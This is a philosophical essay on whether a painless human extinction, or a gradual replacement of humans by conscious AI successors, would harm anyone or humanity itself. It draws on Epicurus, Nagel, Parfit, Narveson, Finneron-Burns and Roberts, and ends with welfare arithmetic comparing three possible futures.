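# Whether human extinction or replacement by AI would harm humanity itself when no individual is harmed

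## The cases and the argument that no one is harmed

Human extinction is the permanent disappearance of the human species. For most of Western history hardly anyone thought it possible. In the prevailing picture of nature, the Great Chain of Being, no species could vanish, and Christians were taught to expect a different end for humanity. Early in the nineteenth century, Georges Cuvier and other naturalists showed that species do die out. In 1874 the English philosopher Henry Sidgwick wrote that, on utilitarian principles, a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Few philosophers worked on the subject until the past ten or twenty years, when worry about engineered pandemics and artificial intelligence (AI) brought more of them to it.

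Most of the discussion concerns catastrophes, and it is easy to explain why a catastrophe would be bad: billions of people would suffer and die early. It is harder to say whether anything would be harmed if humanity ended without leaving any person worse off, or gave way over generations to artificial minds. In particular, could this harm humanity as a whole, as distinct from each of the people who make it up?

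### Three ways for humanity to end

Philosophers usually approach this question through imagined cases. The Center for Reducing Suffering, a research organisation, justifies this by pointing out that people can object to an extinction because it involves lethal violence, overrides consent or frustrates what people want, yet an extinction need not involve any of these. Imagining a case without them makes it easier to see whether some other objection remains. But such cases are artificial, and a reader who has agreed to imagine a painless end may still be reacting to a painful one.

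In the sudden case, everyone dies at once, without pain or warning, so nobody is afraid beforehand and nobody is left to grieve. But some eight billion lives are still cut short, and death itself may harm the people who die. Epicurus denied that it does, and whether anyone is harmed in this case depends heavily on whether he was right.

In the childless case, everyone lives a full and contented life, and no one has children. The case comes from the British philosopher Jonathan Glover, who in *Causing Death and Saving Lives* (1977) imagined a drug that would make people infertile but so happy that they would not mind. If everyone now alive took it, the species would end without anyone being killed, and the last generation would be too happy to complain. Glover still thought that ending the human race would be terrible, because he thought it valuable in itself that there should be future people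 with lives worth living.

The childless case assumes that people are happy even as the population ages and dies out. The demographers Swanson and Tayman (2025), in *Human Extinction*, projected what would have followed if births had stopped worldwide in 2024. By 2044 nobody would be under twenty. By 2064 the population would be 4.5 billion, a little over half of what it was in 2024, and from 2089 everyone alive would be at least sixty-five. They date the last death to 2134, assuming that nobody lives past 110, but they think humanity could be effectively gone by 2089 because almost nobody would be left to look after the old. The case must therefore include food, medicine and nursing for an elderly population. It also assumes that people could be content knowing that no one would follow them, which is open to question.

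In the replacement case, people live full lives and have fewer and fewer children, while AI systems take over what humans did until no humans are left. Machines do the nursing, so this case is less contrived than Glover's. It also partly matches actual trends. Swanson and Tayman found that the number of small children for each adult of childbearing age fell by 7.5% between 2019 and 2024, and when they repeated that fall every five years, their projection reached zero humans in 2394. The projection extends a single five-year change over nearly four centuries, and it depends on their view that a lasting recovery in birth rates is implausible. *The Great Filter hypothesis* (2026), a speculative preprint, argues that machines and AI would keep life stable as low fertility shrank the population, and so reinforce a tragedy of the commons in which choices that suit each person add up to a result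 that is bad for everyone. The preprint concludes that extinction is the only plausible outcome largely by dismissing the alternatives for lack of evidence, which is a weak basis for a forecast. It also assumes that the result would be bad for somebody, which is the point in dispute.

The replacement case stipulates that nobody forces the humans out and that the AI successors are conscious, so their lives can go well or badly for them. It also assumes that the successors' characteristics have already been chosen well. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) point out how hard it would be to select the characteristics successors need to thrive, and consider handing the choice to an algorithm. The case leaves open whether humanity would have ended or only changed its form. That depends on what "humanity" means, which Elizabeth Finneron-Burns argues in *‘Humanity’* (2024) is less clear than it looks.

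### Harm, badness and wrongdoing

There are three separate questions about the end of humanity: whether it would harm someone, whether it would be a bad outcome, and whether it would be wrong to bring it about. Much of the disagreement over extinction comes from confusing them.

To harm a subject is to make it worse off than it would otherwise have been, which need not mean worse off than it was before. A doctor who withholds a cure from a stable patient leaves him no worse off than he was yesterday, but she still harms him, because he would have recovered. In *A world without us*, the philosopher Walter Glannon instead describes harm as being worse off than before, and he infers that a harm requires two states of affairs in which the same person exists. Yet he also holds that extinction would be bad for people now alive if it deprived them of further good life. That claim is hard to defend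 on his definition, because a person who dies painlessly in her sleep does not exist afterwards to be in a worse state. Defining harm by comparison with what would otherwise have happened allows the claim.

To call an outcome bad, or worse than another, is to rank whole states of the world. Many people would say that a world with thousands of kinds of beetle is better than a world with one kind, even though no beetle is better off because of the variety. Others would say that a difference cannot be better if it is better for nobody. The definition of harm does not settle which view is right.

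Harm and wrongdoing can occur separately, and only acts can be wrong. A new bakery may harm the old one by taking its customers, though the new baker does nothing wrong. A lodger who reads his landlady's diary wrongs her even if nothing ever comes of it. The same is true of extinction. If an unforeseeable asteroid killed everyone, no one would have done wrong, however great the harm. If someone slipped Glover's drug into the water supply, he would wrong everybody who drank it, even if they were all happier for the rest of their lives.

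A ranking of outcomes implies what people should do only with a further assumption. Melinda Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, shows this with antinatalism, which she describes as the view that an outcome in which humans die out is morally better than one in which they survive for a very long time. If the moral status of a choice follows closely from the ranking of the outcomes, antinatalists must conclude that choosing extinction is obligatory and choosing survival is wrong. Roberts accepts this close connection only provisionally. Someone who rejects it can think that the world would be better with more happy people and still think that no couple does wrong by staying childless.

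### Going extinct and being extinct

The philosopher Émile Torres distinguishes between going extinct, the process of dying out, which may take only an instant, and being extinct, the lasting condition that follows. Torres sorts theories of extinction by their view of being extinct.

On what Torres calls equivalence views, extinction is bad only to the extent that the process of going extinct is bad. If that process involves no suffering or early death, nothing about extinction is bad. On further-loss views, being extinct can also be bad, because of the good lives that no one will live or the sciences and arts left unfinished. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit asked whether the difference is greater between peace and a war that kills 99% of humanity, or between that war and one that kills everybody. He chose the second, because only the deaths of the last 1% end humanity's future.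 On an equivalence view, those deaths count the same as any others.

Torres also identifies pro-extinctionists, who hold that being extinct would be better than continuing, usually because they think human life contains too much suffering or does too much damage to the rest of nature. Most of them still think it would be wrong to kill people to bring about extinction. Glannon cites Roger Crisp's milder position that extinction might be good, given the scale of the suffering ahead. Further-loss theorists also have to assume something about how future lives would go.

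Equivalence theorists find nothing bad in the childless case, while further-loss theorists may find nearly everything that made a violent extinction bad. Equivalence theorists disagree about the sudden case because only some accept Epicurus's view that death is not bad for the person who dies. Further-loss theorists disagree about the replacement case. Those who think an outcome is better the more welfare it contains, no matter whose, may see no loss if the AI successors are numerous and happy, and might even see a gain. Those who care about human music or human families will see an enormous loss. An argument that appeals to "the loss of the future" therefore has to specify what the future was supposed to contain.

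### Shared and collective interests

A person's interests are whatever makes that person fare better or worse. "The interests of humanity" may mean either shared interests or collective interests. A shared interest is one that many individuals each have. For example, all thirty singers in an amateur choir would be better off with a heated rehearsal room, and we can describe this interest fully by going through the singers one at a time. A collective interest belongs to the group itself and cannot be reduced to the interests of its members. Suppose that after some years every singer would rather spend Tuesday evenings elsewhere, and nobody new wants to join. If the choir disbands, no singer loses by it. Anyone who thinks the choir itself loses believes that it has a collective interest.

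Humanity has shared interests, such as clean air and not dying in a war. A collective interest in continuation would instead be humanity's own interest in continuing to exist, and it could remain even if every living person were content for humanity to end with them. Glover's drug would put all of humanity in the same situation as the bored choir.

*The Extinction of the Human Species Won't Matter*, an essay on a philosophy blog, denies that either the species or individuals have an interest in the species' persistence. It argues that the human species has no life projects and hardly exists in any meaningful sense, less so than a tree or a rock, and so can have no interest even in its own persistence. Individuals, on this account, care instead about their children and about institutions, such as countries, that they hope will look after those children. But the essay grants that the things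 people do care about would end if there were no more humans. People who care about those things therefore have a stake in there being humans for at least a while longer, even if they never think about the species. They share this interest, but it derives from their other concerns and could end when their children die.

### The argument

The argument that a painless end of humanity would harm nothing has four premises.

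1. A harm needs a subject, someone or something that it leaves worse off.
2. In the cases described, the end of humanity does not harm the living.
3. It does not harm people who never come to exist.
4. Humanity is not a further subject, over and above individual people, that it could harm.

Therefore, in these cases, the end of humanity harms nothing.

The first premise nearly follows from the definition of harm. On this definition, a scratch harms a painting only if the painting itself can fare well or badly, and few would say it can, even though people do talk of harming paintings. The question of which things count as subjects needs more scrutiny.

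The second premise is more secure in some cases than in others. The childless case is defined in a way that makes the premise very nearly true. In the sudden case, the whole argument depends on the premise, because each of eight billion people loses the rest of their life, and a defender of the argument has to explain why that does not harm them.

Glannon defends the third premise directly. He argues that merely possible people are not identifiable individuals with an interest in existing, so failing to exist does not deprive them of anything. Combined with the claim that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for some particular person, this gives a person-affecting view, on which the absence of future generations is no ground for regret.

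The fourth premise concerns humanity itself, and the reasons people commonly give for it are hasty. The fact that the species has no life projects, for example, doesn't settle the matter, because a tree has no projects either and drought is arguably bad for it. The premise may still be true, but it needs a better account of what it takes for a thing to have interests, and of whether any group could meet those conditions.

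Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion follows only if the list of those who could be harmed is complete, and the list leaves out the dead. A composer who wrote for later centuries, or parents who gave up a great deal so that their family line would continue, might have a stake in what happens after they die, even if no one now living shares it. Leaving out the AI successors in the replacement case is less serious. They are also subjects, but replacement does not make them worse off, since they would not have existed without it.

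The conclusion also does not show that the end of humanity would not matter, although people tend to infer this. Glannon allows that extinction might be bad in an impersonal sense if it meant that there would be no more good lives, even though a world without people would be "good or bad for no one". Someone can accept all four premises and the conclusion and still hold that some things have final value, meaning value for their own sake, and that their disappearance is a loss whether or not it leaves anybody worse off. Glover's judgement on his drug was roughly of this kind.

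Each premise also has opponents who think it false. The following sections test the premises, starting with the claim that even the sudden death of everyone would not harm the living.

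## If everyone died painlessly at once

Anyone who thinks that everyone dying painlessly at once would harm nobody has to show that death isn't bad for the person who dies. Epicurus argued that it isn't in his *Letter to Menoeceus*.

### Epicurus and Lucretius

Epicurus argued that things are good or bad for a person only through her awareness ("good and evil imply awareness"). He concluded that death is nothing to us, because it removes all awareness. He also argued that death troubles neither the living nor the dead, because it has not come while we exist and we no longer exist once it has. He thought it foolish to dread something that will not hurt when it arrives.

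These claims are about being dead. Dying can involve a good deal of suffering, and the letter gives no reason to think that suffering harmless. But if everyone died suddenly and painlessly, there would be no such suffering, and nobody would dread the end because nobody would see it coming. Such an extinction would include nothing that an Epicurean would admit to be bad about an ordinary death for the person who dies.

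The letter skips some steps, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002) supplies. On its reconstruction, only painful experiences are bad in themselves, so being dead, which is not an experience, is not bad in itself. A thing can also be bad through its effects, as a leaking gas pipe is, but Epicurus seems to have thought that this requires it to cause something painful. Death causes its victim no experiences, so it is not bad through its effects either. Most of the later debate concerns this claim about effects.

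Some two centuries later, the Roman poet Lucretius put the Epicurean case into verse in *De Rerum Natura* (translated 1916) and compared the time after death to the time before birth. People not yet born felt nothing when the armies of Carthage threatened Rome, and he argued that after death we will feel as little, even if earth were to mingle with sea and sea with sky. He called the ages before our birth a mirror of the time after our death, and said that nobody finds them horrible. He also put the point about existence more plainly than Epicurus had, writing that if misery lies ahead for a man, he "must himself be there" when it comes.

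### What death takes away

The usual reply is that death can be bad for the dead even though they feel nothing. The American philosopher Thomas Nagel argued in *Death* (1970) that if death is bad, it is bad because of the life it takes away, and it need not have unpleasant features of its own. This view, called the deprivation account, rejects the Epicurean idea that things are good or bad for someone only through the experiences they cause. Things can also be good or bad for someone by preventing experiences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a general anaesthetic, which is good for a surgical patient because it prevents pain, but would be bad for him if it made him sleep through a joyful occasion.

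A defender of the account need not quarrel with Epicurus about what makes a life good. Ben Bradley (2009), in *Well-being and death*, holds that pleasure is what makes a life go well, and still concludes that death is generally bad for its victim. His method is to compare two lives:

**value of a death for a person = welfare in her actual life − welfare in the life she would otherwise have had**

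Suppose Ruth dies at 40 but would otherwise have lived to 80, and each year of her life is worth one unit of welfare to her. Her actual life contains 40 units and the longer one would have contained 80, so the value of her death for her is 40 − 80 = −40. If her remaining years would instead have been wretched, at minus one unit each, the longer life would have totaled zero, and the value of her death is 40 − 0 = +40, meaning that death was good for her. Another American philosopher, Fred Feldman, proposed his own formula for such values and, as Kai Draper reports, also concluded that death is often but not always a misfortune. So if everyone died painlessly at once, a few people with nothing but agony ahead would be better off, and everyone else would be worse off.

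Epicurus might object to measuring the loss in years of life. He compared life with food, saying that a sensible person chooses the more pleasant portion over the larger one. By pleasure he meant freedom from pain and trouble, and he thought that someone who had reached that state needed nothing more. Perhaps, then, forty tranquil years are as good as eighty. But the comparison with food doesn't show this, because a person who prefers a small good meal to a large bad one may still prefer two good meals to one.

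A more awkward objection is that the formula implies too many harms. Most people would have had better lives if they had been geniuses, yet it is odd to say that their ordinary intelligence harms them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Draper answers that missing a good does no harm when the good was very improbable. Nagel also thought there must be some limit on how remote a lost possibility can be, and he found it hard to say whether Tolstoy's death at 82 was a misfortune as Keats's at 25 was. These doubts apply to people who might have lived to 150, but hardly to Ruth, who could expect to live the forty years she lost.

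The Epicurean can still insist that nothing harms a person who never feels it. Nagel replied with the example of a man who never finds out that his friends betrayed him. Most of us think the betrayal is bad for him, and that discovering it would hurt because it was already bad. Taylor Cyr's *How Does Death Harm the Deceased?* discusses a possible Epicurean reply, that the betrayed man could at least have found out, whereas the dead cannot find out anything. It also discusses John Martin Fischer's response, which adds a guard, White, who would stop the man from ever finding out. The betrayal seems just as bad for him in this version.

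The betrayed man is still alive, however. Nagel's example closest to death is an intelligent adult whom a brain injury reduces to the mental condition of a contented infant. He does not mind his state, but we pity him because of the person he was and could now be. Martha Nussbaum objected that part of the example's force comes from there still being somebody to pity. The Epicurean can raise this objection to every example other than death, because each has a living subject.

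A case from Jeff McMahan's *Death and the Value of Life* makes this move harder to defend. A man is on holiday on a remote island. On Friday, at home, his life's work collapses. The news would reach him on Monday, but on Sunday a shark kills him. If the collapse was a misfortune for him even though he never heard of it, it is hard to believe that it would not have been one if it had happened just after his death. An Epicurean who relies only on the point that the dead no longer exist has to believe this. He can avoid it by saying that the collapse would not be bad for the man in either case, but then he must say the same about the secret betrayal. I know of no example that would force him to give way. Cyr borrows Fischer's term for this situation, a "dialectical stalemate", but the Epicurean's verdicts are still the less believable ones.

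Nagel answered Lucretius's comparison of the time after death with the time before birth by arguing that the two differ. Ruth would have been alive after 40 if she had not died, but she could not have been alive long before her actual birth, because anyone born much earlier would have been someone else. Fischer's counterexample is a frozen embryo that a clinic could have thawed years earlier. Nagel also had doubts about his argument. In a footnote, he considered Robert Nozick's fantasy of people who grow from ancient spores that could have hatched thousands of years earlier. He thought they might regret the lost millennia, but not in the way people regret death.

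Among other defenders, Feldman accepted that a late birth can be bad for a person, while Fischer and Anthony Brueckner argued that it is rational to care about future pleasures and not about past ones. Their example is a patient who has forgotten whether she had an hour of bliss yesterday or will have it tomorrow, and who hopes it will be tomorrow. Most patients would hope for this, but a follower of Lucretius will ask why the preference is rational, and asserting that it is does not answer the question.

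The formula itself suggests a simpler reply. If a clinic thaws an embryo ten years sooner, the person who grows from it will normally die ten years sooner too, at the same age. The delay therefore doesn't shorten her life, whereas an early death does. A late birth shortens a life only when the date of death would have been the same either way, as it would be if everyone died at once. Someone who was 40 when everyone died would have lived to 50 if she had been born ten years earlier. It does not seem strange to call her unlucky in that respect, so Feldman's conclusion is easier to accept than it first appears.

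### The timing problem

Epicurus's remark that death and the person are never present together suggests an argument that Ruth's death at 40 is not bad for her. The argument is that whatever is bad for someone must be bad for her at some time. Ruth is well at 39, and after 40 she no longer exists, so there is no time at which her death is bad for her.

Some philosophers date the harm to the moment of death, when Ruth's loss becomes certain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts this, comparing death to an infection. Catching flu is bad for a person, but it makes her worse off while she is ill, not at the moment of infection. George Pitcher's work suggests the harm begins earlier. If at 39 Ruth wants to see her son grow up, and her death at 40 will defeat that desire, then perhaps she is already worse off at 39. This assumes that a thwarted desire can be bad for someone who never notices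 it. Epicurus would deny that, and Bradley, as a hedonist, cannot rely on it. Pitcher's view also poorly fits the case where everyone dies at once, because newborns have hardly any desires about the future but have the most years to lose.

Bradley places the harm after death. On his view, Ruth is worse off between 40 and 80, when she would have been living well. The Epicurean asks who is worse off then. One answer is that past people are as real as present ones, only elsewhere in time, so we can still speak truly of Socrates and of Ruth. But we also have to say how well off Ruth is at 60, twenty years after her death, to compare that with how well off she would have been. A living person having a blank day might have a well-being level of zero, but a bag of concrete has no level at all, and the dead seem to be in the same position. A review of Bradley's book *Well-being and Death* in Notre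 Dame Philosophical Reviews reports that most theorists reject his dating for the related reason that something that does not exist cannot accrue harm.

Nagel thought it a mistake to look for the date at which death harms someone, because her misfortune need not have a definite place in time even though she does. Feldman argues that it is always true that Ruth's life contains less welfare than it would have if she had not died at 40, just as it is always true that six is less than seven, so there is no need to find a year in which the difference happens.

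This seems to me the best answer, because it matches what the formula does. Bradley's subtraction uses the totals for the life Ruth lived and a longer life she could have lived, and she would have been present for every year in both. It needs no figure for Ruth at sixty. Although the Epicurean will say that a difference between two totals is arithmetic and does not happen to anyone, this difference concerns someone who existed and whose life was cut short. His demand for a date is reasonable for bruises and toothache, but whether it also holds for deprivations is the point in dispute, so the timing problem gives no new reason to accept his view.

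### When no one survives

Ordinary deaths harm other people as well as the one who dies, and Epicureans do not deny the harm to others. Lucretius described mourners weeping without end at the pyre and argued against such grief. If everyone died at once, no one would be left to mourn or to finish a half-built bridge, and there would be no orphans to bring up.

Everyone dying at once changes little for the deprivation account. Ruth loses forty years whether she dies alone or with everyone else, and billions of others lose years of life too. It changes a great deal for the Epicurean, because the only harm he recognised in a painless death was to the survivors, and here there are none. Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everybody. If both wars were painless and instantaneous, the Epicurean view would imply that the first harms tens of millions of bereaved survivors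 and the second harms no one. An Epicurean can accept this ranking because it concerns only harm, and he may have other reasons to dread the second war. But anyone who finds the ranking absurd has a reason to reject his view of death.

Lucretius also offered a consolation, in which Nature scolds an old man who complains about dying and tells him to "make room for sons", because the matter in our bodies must go to later generations, who will die in their turn. This consolation fails when everyone dies at once, since no later generations need the room and many of the dead are children, who have had little of the life that Nature tells the old man to give up. Lucretius's main argument does not depend on the consolation, though the consolation may have made it more persuasive to readers.

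Simultaneous death also makes it harder to say what would otherwise have happened. In *A good exit*, an article on how our species should end, Handfield gives Bradley's principle in its general form. An event's value for a person is the value for her of the actual world minus the value for her of the most similar world in which the event does not occur. Which world is most similar depends on which features we hold fixed. Suppose a gamma-ray burst kills everyone, and we ask how bad Ruth's death was for her. If we hold the burst fixed, the most similar world without her death may be one in which she alone survives, wandering among bodies, and death might be better for her than that. By applying the same reasoning to each of the eight billion people, we could conclude, absurdly, that the burst harmed none of them. The mistake is to treat each death as a separate event. To find out how the end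 of humanity affected Ruth, we have to compare the actual world with one in which the extinction does not happen, where she lives her forty years among other people.

### Killing without harm

If a person rather than a gamma-ray burst killed everyone painlessly at once, we would want to say that he did something monstrous. Can an Epicurean say that?

McMahan rejects the Epicurean argument but offers a defence of it. We usually assume that if going on living would be good for Ruth, then dying must be worse for her. McMahan suggests that this assumption holds only when the person exists in both outcomes. An Epicurean could therefore say that more life would be good for Ruth although death would not be bad for her. Her death would still be bad in a way McMahan calls quasi-impersonal, because it would prevent something that would have been good for someone, and that could be a reason not to kill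 her.

A problem with this defence is that it also applies to a couple who decide against a child, since they too shut out something that would have been good for someone, if the child would have been happy. On this view, Ruth's death and the absence of her never-conceived sister are bad in the same way. Likewise, killing eight billion people and a worldwide decision to stay childless might differ in their victims' consent or in the number of good years lost, but not in the kind of badness. McMahan's own view, which returns to the deprivation account, is that death differs from never existing because it always happens to actual people and can deprive them of what would have been good for them.

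An Epicurean could say that some acts wrong people without harming them. A lodger who reads his landlady's diary wrongs her, and so does someone who kills her without her consent. But this does not easily explain why killing is so much worse than reading a diary. An Epicurean cannot give the natural explanation, that the landlady loses everything. He might say that she would object far more strongly to being killed, but Epicurus thought that people who regard death as a great evil are confused, and it would be strange if the gravest of wrongs depended on a confusion. Epicurus does tie a pleasant life to a just one in his letter, so an Epicurean could call the killer unjust. That would still not explain why the killing is an injustice to the dead.

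The sudden case is free of individual harm only if Epicurus is right that death does not harm the person who dies. The childless and replacement cases do not depend on this claim. In both, Ruth lives to 80, as she would have if people had kept having children, so the value of humanity's end for her is 80 − 80 = 0. This calculation assumes that a year of life is worth as much to her when nobody will come after her.

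## People who would never be born

If people had kept having children, Ruth might have had a grandson. In the childless case, he and billions of others who might have enjoyed their lives never exist. The argument's third premise is that this does not harm them, because none of them exists to be worse off.

Even people who accept this often feel that so many missing lives must make the outcome worse. Person-affecting views rule that out, since the outcome is not worse for anyone in particular.

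### Making people happy

Jan Narveson gave an early statement of the idea in *Utilitarianism and New Generations* (1967). He was replying to the common objection that utilitarianism, the theory that we ought to promote the general happiness, requires people to have as many children as possible, so long as the children's happiness would exceed their misery. Narveson answered that, under utilitarianism, if a person exists, that person should be as happy as possible, and that this implies nothing about how many people there should be.

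He illustrated this with a kingdom called Fervia, whose king announces that the general happiness of the Fervians is about to rise because a city of extremely happy Martians will soon join the kingdom. The average does rise, but no Fervian is any happier. Narveson thought that the argument for having a happy child relies on the same trick. If the birth does not affect anyone else, only the child's own happiness can have increased. But the child was not less happy before his birth, and would not have been less happy if his parents had never had him, because a child who does not exist has no level of happiness to compare.

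Narveson allowed that a child's effects on other people can matter, and that people might even have a duty to have children if the population would suffer otherwise. He also held that it is wrong to have a child who would foreseeably be miserable, because the parents could have prevented that misery, whereas a couple who stay childless have failed nobody. He later summed up his position as "in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, calls this the intuition of neutrality and says he shares it, though he ends up rejecting it. Parfit's *On Doing the Best for Our Children* uses the label "person-affecting" and contrasts Narveson's principle with impersonal ones such as "We ought to increase happiness".

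At the end of his 1967 paper, Narveson denied that a universe with people in it would be morally better than one without, at least on utilitarian grounds, and he treated any preference for people as a matter of taste. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart had said he could not help preferring a universe of two million happy beings to one with a million equally happy ones. Narveson replied that nobody has a duty to create more duties, just as a duty to keep promises does not oblige us to make as many promises as we can. This is a good reply to the claim that we must create people, but Smart was ranking universes, and he could think the larger one better without thinking that anyone had a duty to create it.

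### Choices that change who is born

Parfit's best-known objection to person-affecting views concerns people who will certainly exist. In *The Further Future*, he imagines a community choosing between two energy policies that are both safe for two centuries. One, the Risky Policy, gives people a somewhat higher standard of living during that time but then causes a catastrophe that kills and injures thousands.

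The choice of policy also affects who is born. It changes where people work and whom they meet, and couples who would have met anyway conceive their children at different times. Parfit (1984) argued in *The Non-Identity Problem* that who a person is depends in fact on when she was conceived. After two centuries, the victims of the catastrophe are people who would never have existed under the safe policy. The non-identity problem is that the Risky Policy was not worse for these victims, if their lives were worth living until the catastrophe, or for the people who chose it, who lived a little better.

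*Offsetting the Harms of Extinction* (Da Silva 2015) states what Parfit called the Narrow Person-Affecting Principle, that an outcome cannot be worse if it would be worse for no one. This principle implies that the Risky Policy did not make things go worse. In a recorded talk, Parfit called this kind of implication clearly false and a decisive reason to reject such principles. He instead held the No-Difference view, that killing future people and greatly lowering their quality of life is just as bad when it is worse for no one as when it is worse for someone.

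The non-identity problem challenges the step from "worse for no one" to "not worse". It does not challenge the premise that people who never exist are not harmed. It depends on something like that premise, because the victims have no better alternative only if never existing would not have been better for them. Even someone who rejects the step from "worse for no one" to "not worse" need not think that humanity should continue. They can say that if there are going to be people, it is better that they live well, and have no view about whether there should be any. Both energy policies lead to a populated future, but the childless case does not.

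### Who could object

Finneron-Burns used the contractualism of the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon to ask whether causing extinction would be wrong, rather than whether the outcome would be worse. On this theory, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that no one could reasonably reject. The grounds for rejecting a principle must be an individual's own reasons, so nobody can reject one merely because the world would contain less of something valuable.

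Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong:

- It would prevent millions of people from being born.
- It would mean the loss of rational life and civilisation.
- It would cause existing people pain or death.
- It would cause them psychological trauma.

In "What's Wrong with Human Extinction?", Elizabeth Finneron-Burns argues that a contractualist can object to extinction only because of the pain, death or psychological trauma it would cause existing people. The loss of civilisation doesn't count because it is an impersonal consideration. The unborn have no complaint either, because if a principle leads to someone never existing, there is nobody for it to burden. She adds that existence is not itself an interest, since a person has to exist before she can have interests.

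Under these limits, a killer who painlessly ended everyone's life without warning would still do wrong, because death is an admissible reason for objecting, as pain is. In the childless case, nobody dies early and Glover stipulates that nobody minds, so neither of the admissible reasons applies. An admissible reason would apply if the last generations were in distress.

Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, reply that contractualism does not force this conclusion. They draw on an idea in Parfit's last paper, that existing can be good for a person without being better for her than never existing. Ruth's grandson would have had a good life. If we choose the outcome in which he never exists, which contains nothing good for him, we ignore a reason he would have had. If he did exist, he would be glad to be alive and could object to a principle that would have prevented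 his birth.

Beard and Kaczmarek's best support for this comes from bad lives. If a couple decide not to have a child who would have been in constant agony, they seem to act for the child's sake, although the child never exists to benefit. Beard and Kaczmarek infer that the good or bad in a life can count even when it depends on whether someone comes into existence.

Some philosophers think never existing is equal in value to living a neutral life, one that is neither good nor bad. If they are right, every possible happy person has a serious complaint about not being born. Almost everything we do affects who is born, so possible people could reject almost every principle. Finneron-Burns warns that even everyday activities would then be wrong. Beard and Kaczmarek avoid this by treating possible people's claims as a weaker kind, so that existing people's claims can take priority. They concede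 that a contractualist may still refuse to recognise claims to exist.

If their argument succeeds, it shows that extinction wrongs the unborn, not that it harms them in the sense used here. They speak of "a kind of harm", but they grant that never existing is not worse for the person.

### McMahan's explanation and Roberts's reply

McMahan also thinks the people who could have lived explain why extinction would be bad. His argument begins with Glover's drug. Roberts, who has examined the argument, puts numbers on the case. If people refuse the drug, each living person has a life worth 8 units, and a great many future people have lives worth 10. If everyone takes it, the living have lives worth 10 and no one comes after them. McMahan thinks this outcome would be worse. Since the living gain, he concludes that the explanation must lie with the people who could have lived.

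Roberts says he relies on three claims: possible people matter for their own sakes, and not only for the happiness they would add to the world; they matter even if they never exist; and a good life would benefit them. Roberts accepts all three, and she also thinks that existing can be better for a person than never existing. On her view, Ruth's grandson does suffer a loss, which she is happy to call a harm, so she rejects the third premise as it stands.

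But she doesn't think that the grandson's loss makes the childless outcome worse. On what she calls the loss distinction thesis, a person's loss counts against an outcome only if that person exists in it at some time. When Ruth dies at 40, her loss of forty years counts because she existed in the outcome where she loses them. The grandson's loss doesn't count, because he never exists in the only outcome where he loses anything. McMahan's three claims are compatible with this thesis, so they don't establish that extinction is bad.

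McMahan argues that if a miserable life gives us a reason not to create someone, a happy life must give us a reason to create someone. Roberts can explain the difference by pointing out that the miserable child suffers in an outcome in which he exists, so his suffering counts against that outcome. This also weakens Beard and Kaczmarek's use of the child in agony, because we can explain why the couple were right without claiming that people who never exist have a complaint. The explanation may only restate the asymmetry, however. Roberts argues only that the thesis is credible, and that McMahan would beg the question if he assumed it was false.

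Another of his arguments concerns settling a distant planet. Many of the settlers' descendants would have good lives, and a much smaller number would have miserable ones. If the happy lives count for nothing, settlement seems wrong because of the miserable ones, yet it is surely at least permissible. Roberts replies that each possible person, considered separately, has a far greater chance of a good life than a bad one, and a parent might take a gamble like that for an existing child. She still ranks the world with the miserable people below the one where the planet stays empty. By the same reasoning, a future in which humanity survives and some people are miserable would be worse than a painless end, though choosing survival would be permissible.

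People who are neutral about happy lives don't have to accept that ranking. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, shows why with an example. One person exists, with 5 units of wellbeing. If happy lives are neutral, adding two people at 1 unit each does not make things worse. Having those two people at −1 and 5 instead seems better than having them both at 1, because one person gains much more than the other loses. So the original outcome, with one person, can't be better than the outcome that includes the life at −1. Broome calls this sort of neutrality "greedy" because it can cancel out bad things. Mogensen points out that it can cancel out good things too, so even if humanity's survival had some other value, adding billions of neutral lives might prevent us from calling the outcome better.

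### Adding up three futures

On the total view, an outcome is better the more welfare it contains, no matter who has it. Suppose 8 billion people are alive and each has a life worth 50 units of welfare. The table compares three futures. In the first, nobody comes after them. In the second, 100 more human generations follow, each with 8 billion people at 50 units. In the third, the same total number of AI successors live instead, at 60 units each. The table ignores the years in which humans and successors would overlap.

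| Future (billions of units) | The living | Those who come later | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No one else | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| 100 more human generations | 400 | 40,000 | 40,400 |
| As many AI successors | 400 | 48,000 | 48,400 |

The living do equally well in each future, and the later people or successors would not exist if we chose differently, so they would not be better off. On the person-affecting view, no one is worse off in any of these futures. On the total view, the childless case loses 99% of the welfare that another 100 human generations would have brought about, while replacement produces the most welfare, about a fifth more than human survival. People who object to the end of humanity because of the happiness it would prevent therefore have a strong objection to the childless case but, on these figures, a reason to welcome replacement.

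Similar sums explain why Parfit, in his comparison of the two wars, thought the last 1% of deaths matter so much. Suppose each victim loses 25 units. The war that spares 1% of humanity kills 7.92 billion people, who lose 198 billion units. The war that spares nobody kills another 80 million, who lose 2 billion more. If we count only the victims' losses, the difference between peace and the smaller war is 99 times the difference between the two wars. But suppose the survivors of the smaller war rebuild, and humanity loses ten of its 100 future generations while they do. Counting future lives, the smaller war now causes a loss of 198 + 4,000 = 4,198 billion units, and killing the last 80 million people adds 2 + 36,000 = 36,002 billion. Parfit's ranking then follows, and it would be reversed only if humanity lost about half of its future generations or more while rebuilding.

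The total view has unattractive consequences of its own. It implies Parfit's repugnant conclusion, that for any population with excellent lives, some larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. AI successors make this less far-fetched, because copying digital minds may take few resources. On the figures above, 41,000 billion minds at 1 unit each would be better than the 800 billion future humans. Da Silva argues that large enough gains to people now alive could also make up for the lost future. On the same figures, each of them would have to gain more than 5,000 units, a hundred times what their lives already contain.

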